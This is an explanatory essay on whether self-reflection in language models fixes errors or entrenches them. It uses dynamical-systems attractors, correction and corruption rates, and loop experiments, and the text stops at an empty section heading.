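# Does self-reflection in language models correct errors or deepen the attractor basins around them?

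## What reflection is, what an attractor is, and how to tell correction from entrenchment

Self-reflection in a language model is any step in which the model reviews or criticises its own output and may revise it. Users ask for it ("check your work"), and developers write software that sends an answer back to the model for review. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, do it without being asked. Users and developers hope that this second look will catch mistakes.

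A rival account holds that reflection mostly settles the model further into its first answer. *The Mirror Loop* (2025), a paper on models that repeatedly evaluate their own output, states that without outside information, "the model increasingly rephrases its prior conclusions while preserving their structure". Borrowing from the mathematics of dynamical systems, people who hold this view often say that reflection "deepens the attractor basin" around an answer. The phrase has a precise meaning in mathematics, but most writing about language models uses it much more loosely.

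### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A separate step then picks the token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this step to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The piece the dart hits is the next token. That token is added to the end of the text, and the longer text becomes the model's next input, so a mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it.

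A setting called temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the longest piece takes up the whole line, and the program picks the most probable token every time. This method, called greedy decoding, often falls into loops because each repetition of a phrase makes the next repetition more probable.

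The model can take in only a limited stretch of text, its context window. Aboulalaâ shows that the contents of the window form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. States and steps therefore describe a language model exactly, provided "state" means the whole text in the window. Aboulalaâ also warns that in such a model high probability "means typical, not correct", because the basic training objective rewards fitting existing text and contains no term for truth. Developers of reasoning models add a stage of training that rewards right final answers on problems with checkable solutions. This ties probability more closely to truth on those problems but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right.

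### Reasoning traces and the review cycle

Because every token a model writes becomes input, it can write out intermediate steps and build on them, which is called chain of thought. Reasoning models write an often very long trace of these steps before the final answer. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) says long traces let a model do three things that short ones don't: sustain a derivation, explore alternatives, and return to earlier steps to find and fix errors. Words such as "wait" and "let me check" often mark these returns.

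Those words don't reliably predict what the model does next. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) labels a step as verification when the model double-checks something without abandoning its path, and as backtracking when it rejects the path and goes back. A model can therefore verify many times without ever changing its approach. Reasoning models self-correct more than other models, but according to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), self-correction is not among the behaviours most closely associated with right answers. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that backtracking helped with arithmetic in unusual number bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, but hurt on plain factual questions.

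Reflection can also run as a cycle of separate requests. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes a setup in which a language model writes an answer, a critic comments on it, and a refiner rewrites it. One model can fill all three roles. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts in a row to request an answer, then a review of that answer, then a new answer to the original question with the review still in context.

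Huang and colleagues call revision that uses nothing from outside the model intrinsic self-correction. External feedback is outside information that bears on whether the answer is right, such as an error message from running the code or a retrieved document. Experimenters can introduce external feedback without noticing. Huang and colleagues pointed out that some earlier studies had used the known right answers to decide when to stop revising. The model wrote all the criticism itself, but it could not change a right answer to a wrong one because revision stopped as soon as a right answer appeared.

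A review can leave a right answer alone or make it wrong, and it can leave a wrong answer alone, correct it, or replace it with a different wrong answer. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that a revision makes right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of initially right answers that a revision makes wrong. Neither rate measures changes from one wrong answer to another, which matter a great deal for judging whether models get stuck.

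### States, maps and attractors

In a dynamical system, the state is whatever one tracks from step to step, and the map is the rule that turns the present state into the next one. A small example shows most of what the theory has to offer here. Let the state be a single number x, and let the map be

x → x + 0.5(x − x³).

If the starting value is 0.2, the next values are 0.296, 0.431, 0.607, 0.798 and 0.943, and the sequence approaches 1. Starting at −0.2 gives the same values with a minus sign, so the sequence approaches −1.

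A fixed point is a state that the next step leaves unchanged. This map has three, at −1, 0 and 1, because x − x³ is zero there. A tiny displacement from 0 grows by half at every step, while a displacement of 0.1 from 1 shrinks to about 0.015 in one step. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states move toward and then stay in or near, so 1 and −1 are attractors and 0 is not. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that end in it. Between −1.7 and 1.7, positive starts go to 1 and negative starts go to −1.

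An attractor can also be a cycle. Changing the 0.5 in the map to 1.2 makes the fixed point at 1 stop attracting, and states near it end up alternating forever between about 0.73 and 1.14. This attracting cycle is the stepwise version of a limit cycle. A model that switched between the same two answers at every review would be doing something similar.

Under the identity map, x → x, every state is a fixed point but none is an attractor, because a displaced state stays where it was moved. A model that copied its previous answer forward would behave this way. An answer's survival under review therefore shows only that it is a fixed point. Testing whether it is also an attractor requires changing the answer and seeing whether further review brings it back.

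In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) define basin stability as the probability that a system returns to an attractor after a random push drawn from a stated distribution. They picture a marble on a hilly track under honey, which may or may not roll back to the same dip after being displaced. If the example system starts at 1 and the push is drawn uniformly from −1.5 to +0.5, the system lands between −0.5 and 1.5. It returns to 1 from any positive value, and three quarters of that range is positive, so it returns in 75% of cases.

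Basin stability depends on the assumed distribution of disturbances. The same attractor has a basin stability of 100% for disturbances between −0.5 and +0.5, but 50% for disturbances between −2 and 0. If the basin can't be calculated, one can estimate basin stability by applying random disturbances and counting how often the system returns to the attractor. Menck and colleagues note that 500 trials bring the standard error below 0.023.

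They also show that recovery from small disturbances can be a misleading guide to whether a system will survive larger ones. In their simplified model of the Amazon, forest and savanna are both stable states. As the climate dries, the forest's basin shrinks, so a smaller loss of trees can turn it into savanna. Yet the forest recovers from very small losses just as quickly as before. By analogy, a language model that quickly repairs a typo in its own solution may still be easily moved off that solution by a false premise.

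If −1 is the right answer and 1 the wrong one, a start at 0.2 still runs to the wrong answer, which still recovers from three disturbances in four. If the labels are swapped, the same figures describe a robustly right answer. Stability therefore carries no information about truth unless the way the map is constructed links the two. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, makes this point about language models: "a locked-in hallucination is a stable hallucination".

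In some models that repeatedly update a hidden vector, researchers can compute the attractors, which makes the distinction between correction and entrenchment concrete. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) separates attractors that decode to correct solutions from spurious ones that decode to errors. It also separates broad attractors, which many starting states reach, from deep ones, which hold a state once it has arrived. An attractor can be broad without being deep, so finding that a basin is bigger does not show that it is deeper.

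### When the steps are random

Unlike the example map, which always sends a given state to the same next state, a language model sampled at any temperature above zero is random, so it can leave a basin without any outside disturbance.

In the continuous-time version of the example, x drifts at the rate x − x³ and receives random kicks of strength 0.5 (dX = (X − X³)dt + 0.5dW). The drift corresponds to a landscape with two valleys, at −1 and 1, and a ridge of height ¼ between them. Kramers' law gives the average time to cross from one valley to the other (reviewed in Berglund, 2011, *Kramers' law*). This time grows exponentially with the height of the ridge divided by half the square of the noise strength. In this example, it is about 33 units, whereas a small displacement within a valley dies away in about half a unit. Halving the noise raises the average crossing time to roughly 13,000 units.

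Anyone who watched that second system for a hundred units would almost certainly report that it had settled permanently. Physicists call this behaviour metastability. *Metastability in simple climate models* describes a process that "seems stationary for a long time" before it relaxes to a new state. Experiments on reflection seldom run for more than a few rounds, so they can show that an answer is slow to change, but not that it will never change.

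In the strict sense, a language model that gives every token some chance has no separate basins. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model approaches a single long-run distribution of texts, whatever the prompt. In an experiment with a toy model trained on strings of 0s and 1s, with a window of three digits, this took 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and 300 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the model had not converged after a million steps. With a real vocabulary and a window of many thousands of tokens, the long run is of no practical interest. Many deployed systems also delete the least probable tokens before each draw, which can again create regions the model cannot leave. For language models, then, "basin" has to mean a region that the model leaves slowly compared with the number of rounds anyone runs. Menck and colleagues noted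 that random systems would need a probabilistic notion of a basin.

Every disturbance test also needs a baseline, because runs can diverge by chance. Kaplanski fed a model its own output for 30 steps and found that two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters of text about 35% of the time. If 50% of disturbed runs end in a different cluster, most of that is ordinary drift. The effect should be measured at the end of the run, because a run can change clusters right after a disturbance and return a few steps later.

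Berglund explains that when noise is weak, the waiting time before a system escapes its valley follows an exponential distribution. The chance of leaving in the next minute is therefore the same whether the system has been there for a minute or a year, so a long stay is not evidence that the valley is getting deeper.

### Three claims inside one phrase

"Reflection deepens the basin" can mean three things: persistence, where reflection leaves a wrong answer unchanged; deepening, where each further round makes the model less likely to abandon that answer; or corruption, where reflection turns right answers wrong. These claims need different evidence, and a result that supports one can count against another.

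One way to test whether answers persist through reflection is to start the same question from several different first answers, run the review, and compare the final answers. If reflection corrects errors, the runs should converge on the right answer. If answers persist, the final answers will depend on the first ones. A model that merely copies its first answer would also show this dependence, so a second test has to disturb the answer, for instance by inserting a doubt or altering a step, and check whether the original answer returns more often than it would by random drift.

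The influence of the first answer also depends on the number of rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model revision with constant correction and corruption rates. In their model, the first answer strongly influences the second, but this influence fades over later rounds, and the final accuracy is the same wherever the process began. A test would therefore show dependence on the starting point after one round, but might show none after twenty.

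**Deepening**, the literal meaning of the phrase, is the hardest of the three to establish. The evidence would be an escape rate that falls with further rounds of reflection on the same question. To measure it, one runs a single question many times, takes the runs that still hold the wrong answer after round n, and calculates the share that leave it in round n + 1. A low but constant rate shows that the answer is hard to leave, but not that reflection is making it harder.

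Pooling questions of different difficulty makes the test unreliable. Suppose the model has a 50% chance per round of leaving its wrong answer on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, and these chances never change. The pooled escape rate still falls from 30% in the first round to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, only because the easier questions leave the pool faster.

Real deepening occurs in at least one related case. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when a reasoning model gets stuck repeating the same text, each further repetition becomes more probable the longer the loop runs. They reproduced the effect in a small model trained on walks through a graph, where the walk could either move on from a junction or go back to the start. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that looped forever,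 the model's probability of going back climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly flat.

The rise depends on earlier repetitions remaining in the input. Reflection could deepen an attractor in the same way when the model receives the whole record of its previous reviews, since every "yes, this is correct" adds text supporting the same answer. This mechanism can't operate when the model receives only its latest answer, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Long transcripts are therefore the best place to start looking for deepening.

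**Corruption** is the easiest to measure, because it only requires counting right answers before and after reflection. The useful comparison is with a resampling baseline, which discards the first answer and asks again from scratch, since some right answers would turn wrong then too.

Corruption, in which reflection changes a right answer to a wrong one, does not fit easily with the entrenchment account, though people often cite it as support. A model that stabilised whatever answer it already had would keep its right answers as well as its wrong ones. For the same question to show both persistence and corruption, only the wrong answer can be an attractor, so that runs end in the same error whichever answer they start from. That is a specific pattern that can be tested, whereas a high corruption rate alone is more simply explained by the review prompt making the model change its answers more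 or less at random.

### What counts as the state

All of this assumes agreement about what is moving, but studies of reflection track different things. Some track the wording, some track the answer, and others track numbers inside the model. Several use an embedding, a list of numbers that places a text near others of similar meaning.

| What a study tracks | "Settled" means | What remains open |
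|---|---|---|
| The text | Each version nearly repeats the last | Whether the content is right |
| Its position in an embedding space | The points stay close together | Small edits that reverse the answer |
| The final answer | The same answer returns | Changes in the reasoning behind it |
| Right or wrong | The verdict stays the same | Moves from one wrong answer to another |
| Confidence | The probability of the answer levels off | Whether that probability is deserved |
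| Internal activations | The numbers inside the model stop changing | What those numbers decode to |

Convergence in one row doesn't necessarily mean convergence in another. A text tends to stabilize when a model rewrites it repeatedly, but it can stabilize with an error still in it. A solution's wording can also keep changing while its answer stays the same. Changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong while barely changing its embedding.

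*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured the distance in embedding space between a model's reasoning and its typical output for the same item, before and after reflection. The distance shrank for all five models, by an average of 0.113 for GPT-4o and 0.178 for DeepSeek-R1, but grew by 0.086 for human annotators. This is a reason to suspect that reflection often amounts to writing a fresh typical answer. Whether that helps depends on whether the model's typical answer to the question is right, which distance in embedding space does not measure.

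Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and each round of review spoils six right answers and fixes six wrong ones. Accuracy stays at 60%, so a graph of it looks settled even though twelve answers switch between right and wrong in every round.

The choice of state also depends on how the experimenter builds the loop. Kaplanski compares loops that append each output to a growing transcript with loops that replace the old text with the new. In a replacing loop, injected text can become the next state, so the loop appears to switch almost every time. When Kaplanski showed the model the injected text for one step without writing it into the state, switching fell to between 12% and 32%, so most of the apparent fragility had come from the update rule.

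## Theory: how correction and corruption rates decide where repeated revision ends

The simplest way to analyze repeated revision is to track only whether the current answer to each question is right or wrong. This ignores nearly everything else about the answer, but it keeps the mathematics simple enough to do by hand and is enough to work out when repeated revision could trap a model in an error.

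### One round of revision

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then reviews every answer once, with a correction rate c of 15% and a corruption rate γ of 5%. The review fixes 3 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy falls to 79%, even though the model is three times as likely to fix an error as to spoil a right answer.

In general, if p₀ is the accuracy before the review and p₁ the accuracy after it, the review adds a fraction c of the wrong answers and removes a fraction γ of the right ones:

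p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ.

This is bookkeeping, with no assumption about how models behave. As Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out, it holds exactly on any set of questions for which both answers are on record. Accuracy rises when the right-hand side is above zero, which rearranges to

c/γ > p₀/(1 − p₀).

The right-hand side is now the odds that the first answer was right, which are 3 to 1 for a model that starts at 75% and 19 to 1 for one that starts at 95%. The model at 95% loses accuracy whenever it spoils more than one right answer in 19, even if it fixes every error (c = 100%). Improvement is easier from a lower starting accuracy. With the rates from the example, a model that starts at 60% fixes 6 answers out of 100, spoils 3 and ends at 63%.

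Whether revision raises or lowers accuracy depends heavily on how many first answers were right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, recorded which answers changed when open models revised their own work. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35% of its errors and spoiled 5.4% of its right answers. The ratio of the two rates was 6.4, but the model needed 8.4 to break even, so it lost 1.1 points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B also fixed 35% of its errors and spoiled 19% of its right answers, but it gained 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers had been right. The change in overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how well a model corrects its errors or preserves its right answers.

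Many papers report only the accuracy before and after revision, which can leave the correction and corruption rates almost completely undetermined. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction on GSM8K. Reitich worked out that GPT-4 could have fixed anywhere from none of its nine errors, while spoiling eight right answers, to all nine, while spoiling seventeen. When Huang and colleagues used the known answers to protect right answers from revision, the total rose from 191 to 195, so GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four errors.

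### Many rounds

Yang and colleagues extend the bookkeeping to repeated revision by assuming that c and γ stay the same in every round. If pₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, the next round keeps a fraction 1 − γ of the right answers and adds a fraction c of the wrong ones:

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)pₜ + c(1 − pₜ).

One accuracy is left unchanged by this rule. Setting pₜ₊₁ equal to pₜ and solving gives p* = c/(c + γ). Subtracting p* from both sides of the rule then shows what happens to the distance from it:

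pₜ₊₁ − p* = (1 − c − γ)(pₜ − p*).

Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − c − γ, so after t rounds

pₜ = p* + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(p₀ − p*).

With c = 0.15 and γ = 0.05, accuracy tends to 75%, and its distance from that limit shrinks by a fifth each round. The model that starts at 80% falls to 79%, then 78.2%, and is at 76.6% after five rounds. The model that starts at 60% rises to 63%, then 65.4%, and is at 70.1% after five rounds.

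The limit is also the break-even accuracy from the one-round condition. Models that start above it lose accuracy through revision and models that start below it gain, so two teams could test procedures with identical correction and corruption rates and publish opposite conclusions about whether self-correction works.

The factor 1 − c − γ is the probability that a right answer stays right minus the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, so it measures how much the next answer depends on the present one. On a single question, a value of zero means that the present answer has no effect on whether the next one is right. A value close to 1 means that accuracy hardly changes. If c and γ add up to more than 1, the factor is negative and accuracy alternates between above and below its limit. Yang and colleagues report that the factor is between 0 and 1 in practice.

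If γ is zero, as with a perfect outside checker that protects every right answer, the limit is 100% for any c above zero. Intrinsic self-correction has no such checker and its accuracy approaches c/(c + γ), so Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". That seems too strong, because a limit of 75% is still an improvement for a model that starts at 60%, and the limit depends on the prompt. Their usual prompt asked the question again. When they used "Are you sure?" instead, Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a limit below its starting point. This suggests that other prompts could raise the limit.

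The formula also assumes that every answer goes back for another review. This is false for pipelines that stop as soon as the model accepts an answer, because any error it accepts is final.

### Where the basins went

At the limit, accuracy stays constant, but individual answers keep changing. In the example, each round still corrects 3.75 of every hundred answers and corrupts another 3.75. A wrong answer lasts 6.7 rounds on average and a right one lasts 20. Because the influence of the first answer fades, there are no separate basins here, and the only attractor is the overall mix of 75% right and 25% wrong answers.

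This is a problem for the entrenchment account, and it would be easy to miss in a short experiment. At a correction rate of 15%, 44% of wrong answers stay wrong through five reviews in a row, so an observer might well conclude that the model was stuck.

Real trapping requires rates at or near zero on particular questions:

| Rates on one question | Where repeated revision ends |
|---|---|
| c and γ both between 0 and 1 | Nowhere: the answer keeps switching, and the start stops mattering |
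| c above 0, γ = 0 | Right, from any start |
| c = 0, γ above 0 | Wrong, from any start |
| c = 0, γ = 0 | Wherever it began |

Only the last row has two basins. The third row shows the pattern mentioned earlier, in which persistence and corruption occur together. Both rows need a correction rate of zero, or one too low to tell from zero in the number of rounds people run. At c = 1%, for instance, 95% of wrong answers survive five rounds.

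A correction rate of zero may have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The procedure asked the model to reply KEEP or CHANGE. It replied KEEP 869 times. On another 432 questions, a third of the total, the software kept the old answer by default, so the run fits the last row of the table partly because of the code.

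There is better evidence that some questions have correction rates near zero. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, so the model was able to change its answers. Some of the persistence may come from the prompt, which told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. But a fresh chat, with no earlier answers in view, corrected none of the 81. This suggests that the errors come from the model itself rather than from a basin created by the conversation. The fresh chat is informative only if it used a new random sample, because greedy decoding would have reproduced the first answer.

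### How a mix of questions imitates deepening

Pooling easy and hard questions, as in the earlier example, makes the escape rate seem to fall because the easy ones are corrected first. The effect can be large if some questions have correction rates near zero. Suppose the first review fixes 20 of 100 wrong answers, and no right answer ever becomes wrong. Every question could have a correction rate of 20%, or half could have a rate of 40% and the other half a rate of zero.

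| Round | All alike: still wrong | All alike: share fixed this round | Half and half: still wrong | Half and half: share fixed this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20% | 80 | 20% |
| 2 | 64 | 20% | 68 | 15% |
| 3 | 51 | 20% | 61 | 11% |
| 4 | 41 | 20% | 56 | 7% |
| 5 | 33 | 20% | 54 | 5% |

In the mixed case, the pooled correction rate falls by three quarters over five rounds, and yet no question became any harder to leave.

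A pooled rate can fall over time even if no individual's rate does. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, use the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls the longer they have been out. This can happen even if each person's risk is constant, when there are two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", and the second group goes back to prison early. Vaupel and Yashin also show that the pooled rate can eventually fall while the risk rises for everyone who has any risk at all. Similarly, the pooled correction rate in reflection can fall even while fixable errors become easier to fix.

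Language models show the same effect even when deepening is impossible. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts by the Pythia family of models at 128 competition maths problems. Every attempt started from scratch, so no attempt could influence a later one. On each problem, the chance that all attempts had failed therefore shrank exponentially. Averaged over the problems, it shrank much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates made up most of the remaining failures. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first attempt would solve half the problems, the second a third of the remainder, and the third a quarter of what remained after that.

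A plateau in the correction rate does not by itself show why correction stopped improving. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the share of errors DeepSeek corrected levelled off at 20% after one round of reflection, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round and reached 68% and 61%. It proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors in how they set up a problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic slips that a second look can catch. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. This difference in the mix of errors is a plausible explanation, but a model that became more committed to its wrong answers after the first round would produce the same plateau.

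A mixture of easy and hard questions can also make a model look attached to its first answer when it is not. For example, a model might discard its answer each round and start again, with a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. In the pooled results, 82% of right answers stay right and 18% of wrong answers become right. The factor 1 − c − γ is then 0.64, which looks like considerable persistence, even though it is zero on each individual question. A resampling baseline on the same questions would reveal this, because it would also produce 0.64.

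### Do the rates stay constant?

The many-round formula assumes that the correction and corruption rates stay constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues argue that this holds for a single question because the model is given only its latest answer, so nothing in its input indicates the round. They assume that it also holds for a whole dataset. For the reason given earlier, that can't be exactly true of a mixed set of questions, so the size of the error has to be measured.

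Their experiments used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets covering maths, coding, instruction following, reading and general knowledge. They measured the starting accuracy and the two rates in a single round, used these to predict accuracy in later rounds, and plotted the predictions against the measured accuracy over five rounds. The two curves are close together. Besides the results for Llama3-8B, they show GLM4-9B on all eight datasets and all eight models on BoolQ. They did not run all 64 combinations, which would have been very expensive.

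They also set the starting accuracy to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% by choosing which answers Llama3-8B would revise. When their samples contained no wrong answer to a question, they made one by cutting a right answer short. Accuracy converged to the same value from every start. This is close to the test for persistence described earlier, and the result counts against the entrenchment account. If the model had kept whatever answer it was given on a fifth of the questions, the runs from 0% and 100% would have finished 20 points apart.

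But the result excludes only one kind of trapping. Suppose that 75 questions out of 100 have a correction rate of 20% and a corruption rate of zero, while the other 25 have a corruption rate of 20% and a correction rate of zero. Three quarters of the questions then end up permanently right and a quarter permanently wrong. In both groups, the gap between current and final accuracy shrinks by a fifth per round, so overall accuracy tends to 75% along the same curve as in the earlier example, whatever the starting accuracy. Every answer here ends up trapped, whereas none did in the earlier example, so a plot of accuracy against rounds cannot show which case applies, however well the theory fits it.

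The correction and corruption rates themselves can show whether answers are trapped. If the starting answers are 60% right in both groups, the pooled rates are 15% and 5% in the first round. After five rounds they have dropped to about 7% and 1%, because more of the remaining errors are on questions the model can't fix. Constant rates over many rounds would therefore be evidence against trapping. Yang and colleagues report in an appendix that both rates stay "nearly constant", but only for Llama3-8B. For that model, under a prompt that just repeats the question, the case against widespread entrenchment is decent. For the other seven models, it rests on accuracy curves, which can't show whether answers are trapped.

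*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses the same two-state chain to decide when revision is worth the extra computation. The system skips revision if the first answer's estimated chance of being right is above the calculated limit, and otherwise stops once the predicted accuracy is high enough. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on five maths benchmarks, the calculated limit differed from the measured accuracy by an average of 2.88 points. The error was at most 0.1 points on three benchmarks, so it must have averaged about 7 on the other two. The close matches are also weaker evidence for the model than they appear if the rates came from the same long runs, since corrections and corruptions have to balance once accuracy has settled. Wang and colleagues used average rates for each dataset because their estimates for individual questions were too unstable. They call the two-state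 model a deliberately coarse abstraction. It may be good enough for saving computation, but the averaging removes the differences between questions that would reveal a trap.

### Whose rates are they?

Reitich's experiments are strong evidence that c and γ are not fixed traits of a model. In one of them, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and got 419 right. Reitich then had it solve each problem again while showing it a worked solution by Mistral, a weaker model. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was shown Llama's solutions instead, it fixed 263 of its 327 errors and changed only 10 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

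In both cases the solution came from another model, so neither is self-reflection. In a second experiment, which is closer, Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the same request came with additional material written by Mistral, it broke 100. The programs, core instruction and tests were identical, so the extra text more than tripled the corruption rate. A growing transcript of past reviews also adds text, so rates measured in the first round of a long conversation may not still hold in the fifth.

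Reitich also tested whether rates measured on some problems predict results on others. The arithmetic problems had five levels of depth, based on how many operations were nested inside one another. When the new problems had the same mix of depths as the old ones, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points on average. When Reitich reweighted the new problems so that only one depth counted, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8 points, which was possible because the problem generator labelled the depth. GSM8K has no such labels, and Reitich found that visible features such as question length only weakly separated fixable errors from unfixable ones, so it is hard to sort the questions into groups with different rates.

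The many-round formula also assumes that an answer's history does not matter. A right answer that the model had from the start must be as likely to survive the next round as one it has just corrected. Reitich tested this assumption on a chain of two different steps. Mistral first revised its answers with Llama's solutions in view, and a third model, Qwen 2.5, then checked the results and replaced those it judged wrong. If history does not matter, multiplying the rates of the two steps should give the rates for the whole chain. Across three batches of 600 problems, the largest discrepancy within any group of problems was between 3 and 13 percentage points, and the average was smaller.

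Prediction on a new batch was worse. With pooled rates, the calculation overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on systems of two equations and by 11 points on the deepest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut these errors to 2 and 6 points, so most of the error came from pooling unlike problems, not from history. The same check would be useful for one model repeatedly revising its own answer, where history seems more likely to matter.

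### Which wrong answer?

Comparing only the first and last answers misses changes in between, even in the two-state picture. *BiVerify* (2026), which tests a method for checking mathematical solutions, tracked answers through several revisions. It found 27 that became right and then went wrong again, and 16 that went wrong and then recovered. A before-and-after table would count the first group as errors the model never fixed and the second as right answers it never changed.

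Treating all wrong answers as one state loses more information. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compared two versions of a correction method in runs that used the known answer to check each attempt. On problems that took more than one correction, consecutive attempts gave the same answer 47% of the time with one version and 52% with the other. Nearly all of these attempts were wrong, since a right one would have ended the run, so the model moved from one wrong answer to another about half the time. In a two-state record, both this switching and entrenchment in the first answer appear as an unbroken series of wrong answers.

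Because of this blind spot, errors can seem to deepen even on a single question when they don't. Suppose 100 runs of one question produce two different errors, 50 of each. Each round of review fixes the first error 40% of the time and never fixes the second. Counting only right and wrong answers gives the half-and-half columns of the table above, where the correction rate falls from 20% to 5%, although neither error becomes harder to fix. A test for deepening therefore has to follow one particular wrong answer, even when every run uses the same question.

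Having several possible wrong answers also weakens the argument that a single question must have constant rates. The question's correction rate is an average over the wrong answers the model might currently give, and that average changes as the model switches between them. BoolQ, the dataset on which Yang and colleagues compared all eight models, can't show this problem because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer.

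## Loop experiments: what happens when a model keeps rewriting a text

In another group of experiments, a model rewrites a text, then rewrites the result, and so on for ten or more rounds, while the experimenter measures how much the text changes each time. Tracking the text can show which wrong answer a model gives and whether its wording is still changing, which a record of right and wrong answers can't.

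One common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. It is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common. The distance can be small even when the edit reverses the meaning. Changing "The drug is effective" to "The drug is ineffective" takes two insertions, and the longer sentence has 23 characters, so the distance is 0.087.

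The other common measure is the distance between embeddings. A separate neural network turns each text into a list of several hundred or more numbers, which serve as coordinates that place similar texts near each other. Researchers can treat a run as a path through this space and sort the end points into clusters. The coordinates mix topic, style and tone, so the two sentences about the drug would probably lie close together.

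### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English texts for 15 rounds, each time working only from the latest version. The wording usually began to alternate between two phrasings rather than drift further and further from the original. A sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate switched between a version that began "In this way" and one that began "In this manner", and the ninth version differed from the seventh by a single word.

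To measure this, Wang and colleagues took the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, and subtracted it from 1. A score of 1 means the text repeats exactly every second round. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences, and Llama3-70B, whose cycle was relatively weak, scored 0.60. Even a prompt that demanded more varied grammar only lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. With that prompt, versions two rounds apart differed by an average of 0.33, while a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68.

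The task itself largely explains the two-step cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so the model can't return the same text, which rules out a fixed point. But the previous version is a good paraphrase of the current one, and the model already assigns its wording a high probability, so the model can return to it. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. The cycle's length therefore depends on what the prompt forbids, and the attractor is a property of the model and the prompt together.

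The cycle persisted under random switching among four prompts and among four models. A higher temperature widened the gap between versions, but they kept alternating until the output became nonsense. The procedure favoured settling, though, because the model wrote ten candidates each round and only the most probable one went forward. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

Wang and colleagues also tried to break the cycle by altering 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. They took this as evidence that the attractor is strong. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because editing the text every round can't show whether a loop returns after a single edit, and because the edits themselves may have directly caused some of the drop.

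The texts also became more predictable to the models over successive rounds. Wang and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is one divided by the model's typical probability for each token. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment on paragraphs, perplexity settled at 1.19, which means a typical probability of about 84% per token. The loop had moved to texts about which the model was more certain. This does not show the basin deepening, because the model saw only the latest version and so could not have grown more certain about any particular text.

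In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly rephrase a text or translate it into another language and back. The models either ended up repeating a small set of sentences or kept producing new ones until the experiment ended.

### Revisions that come to rest

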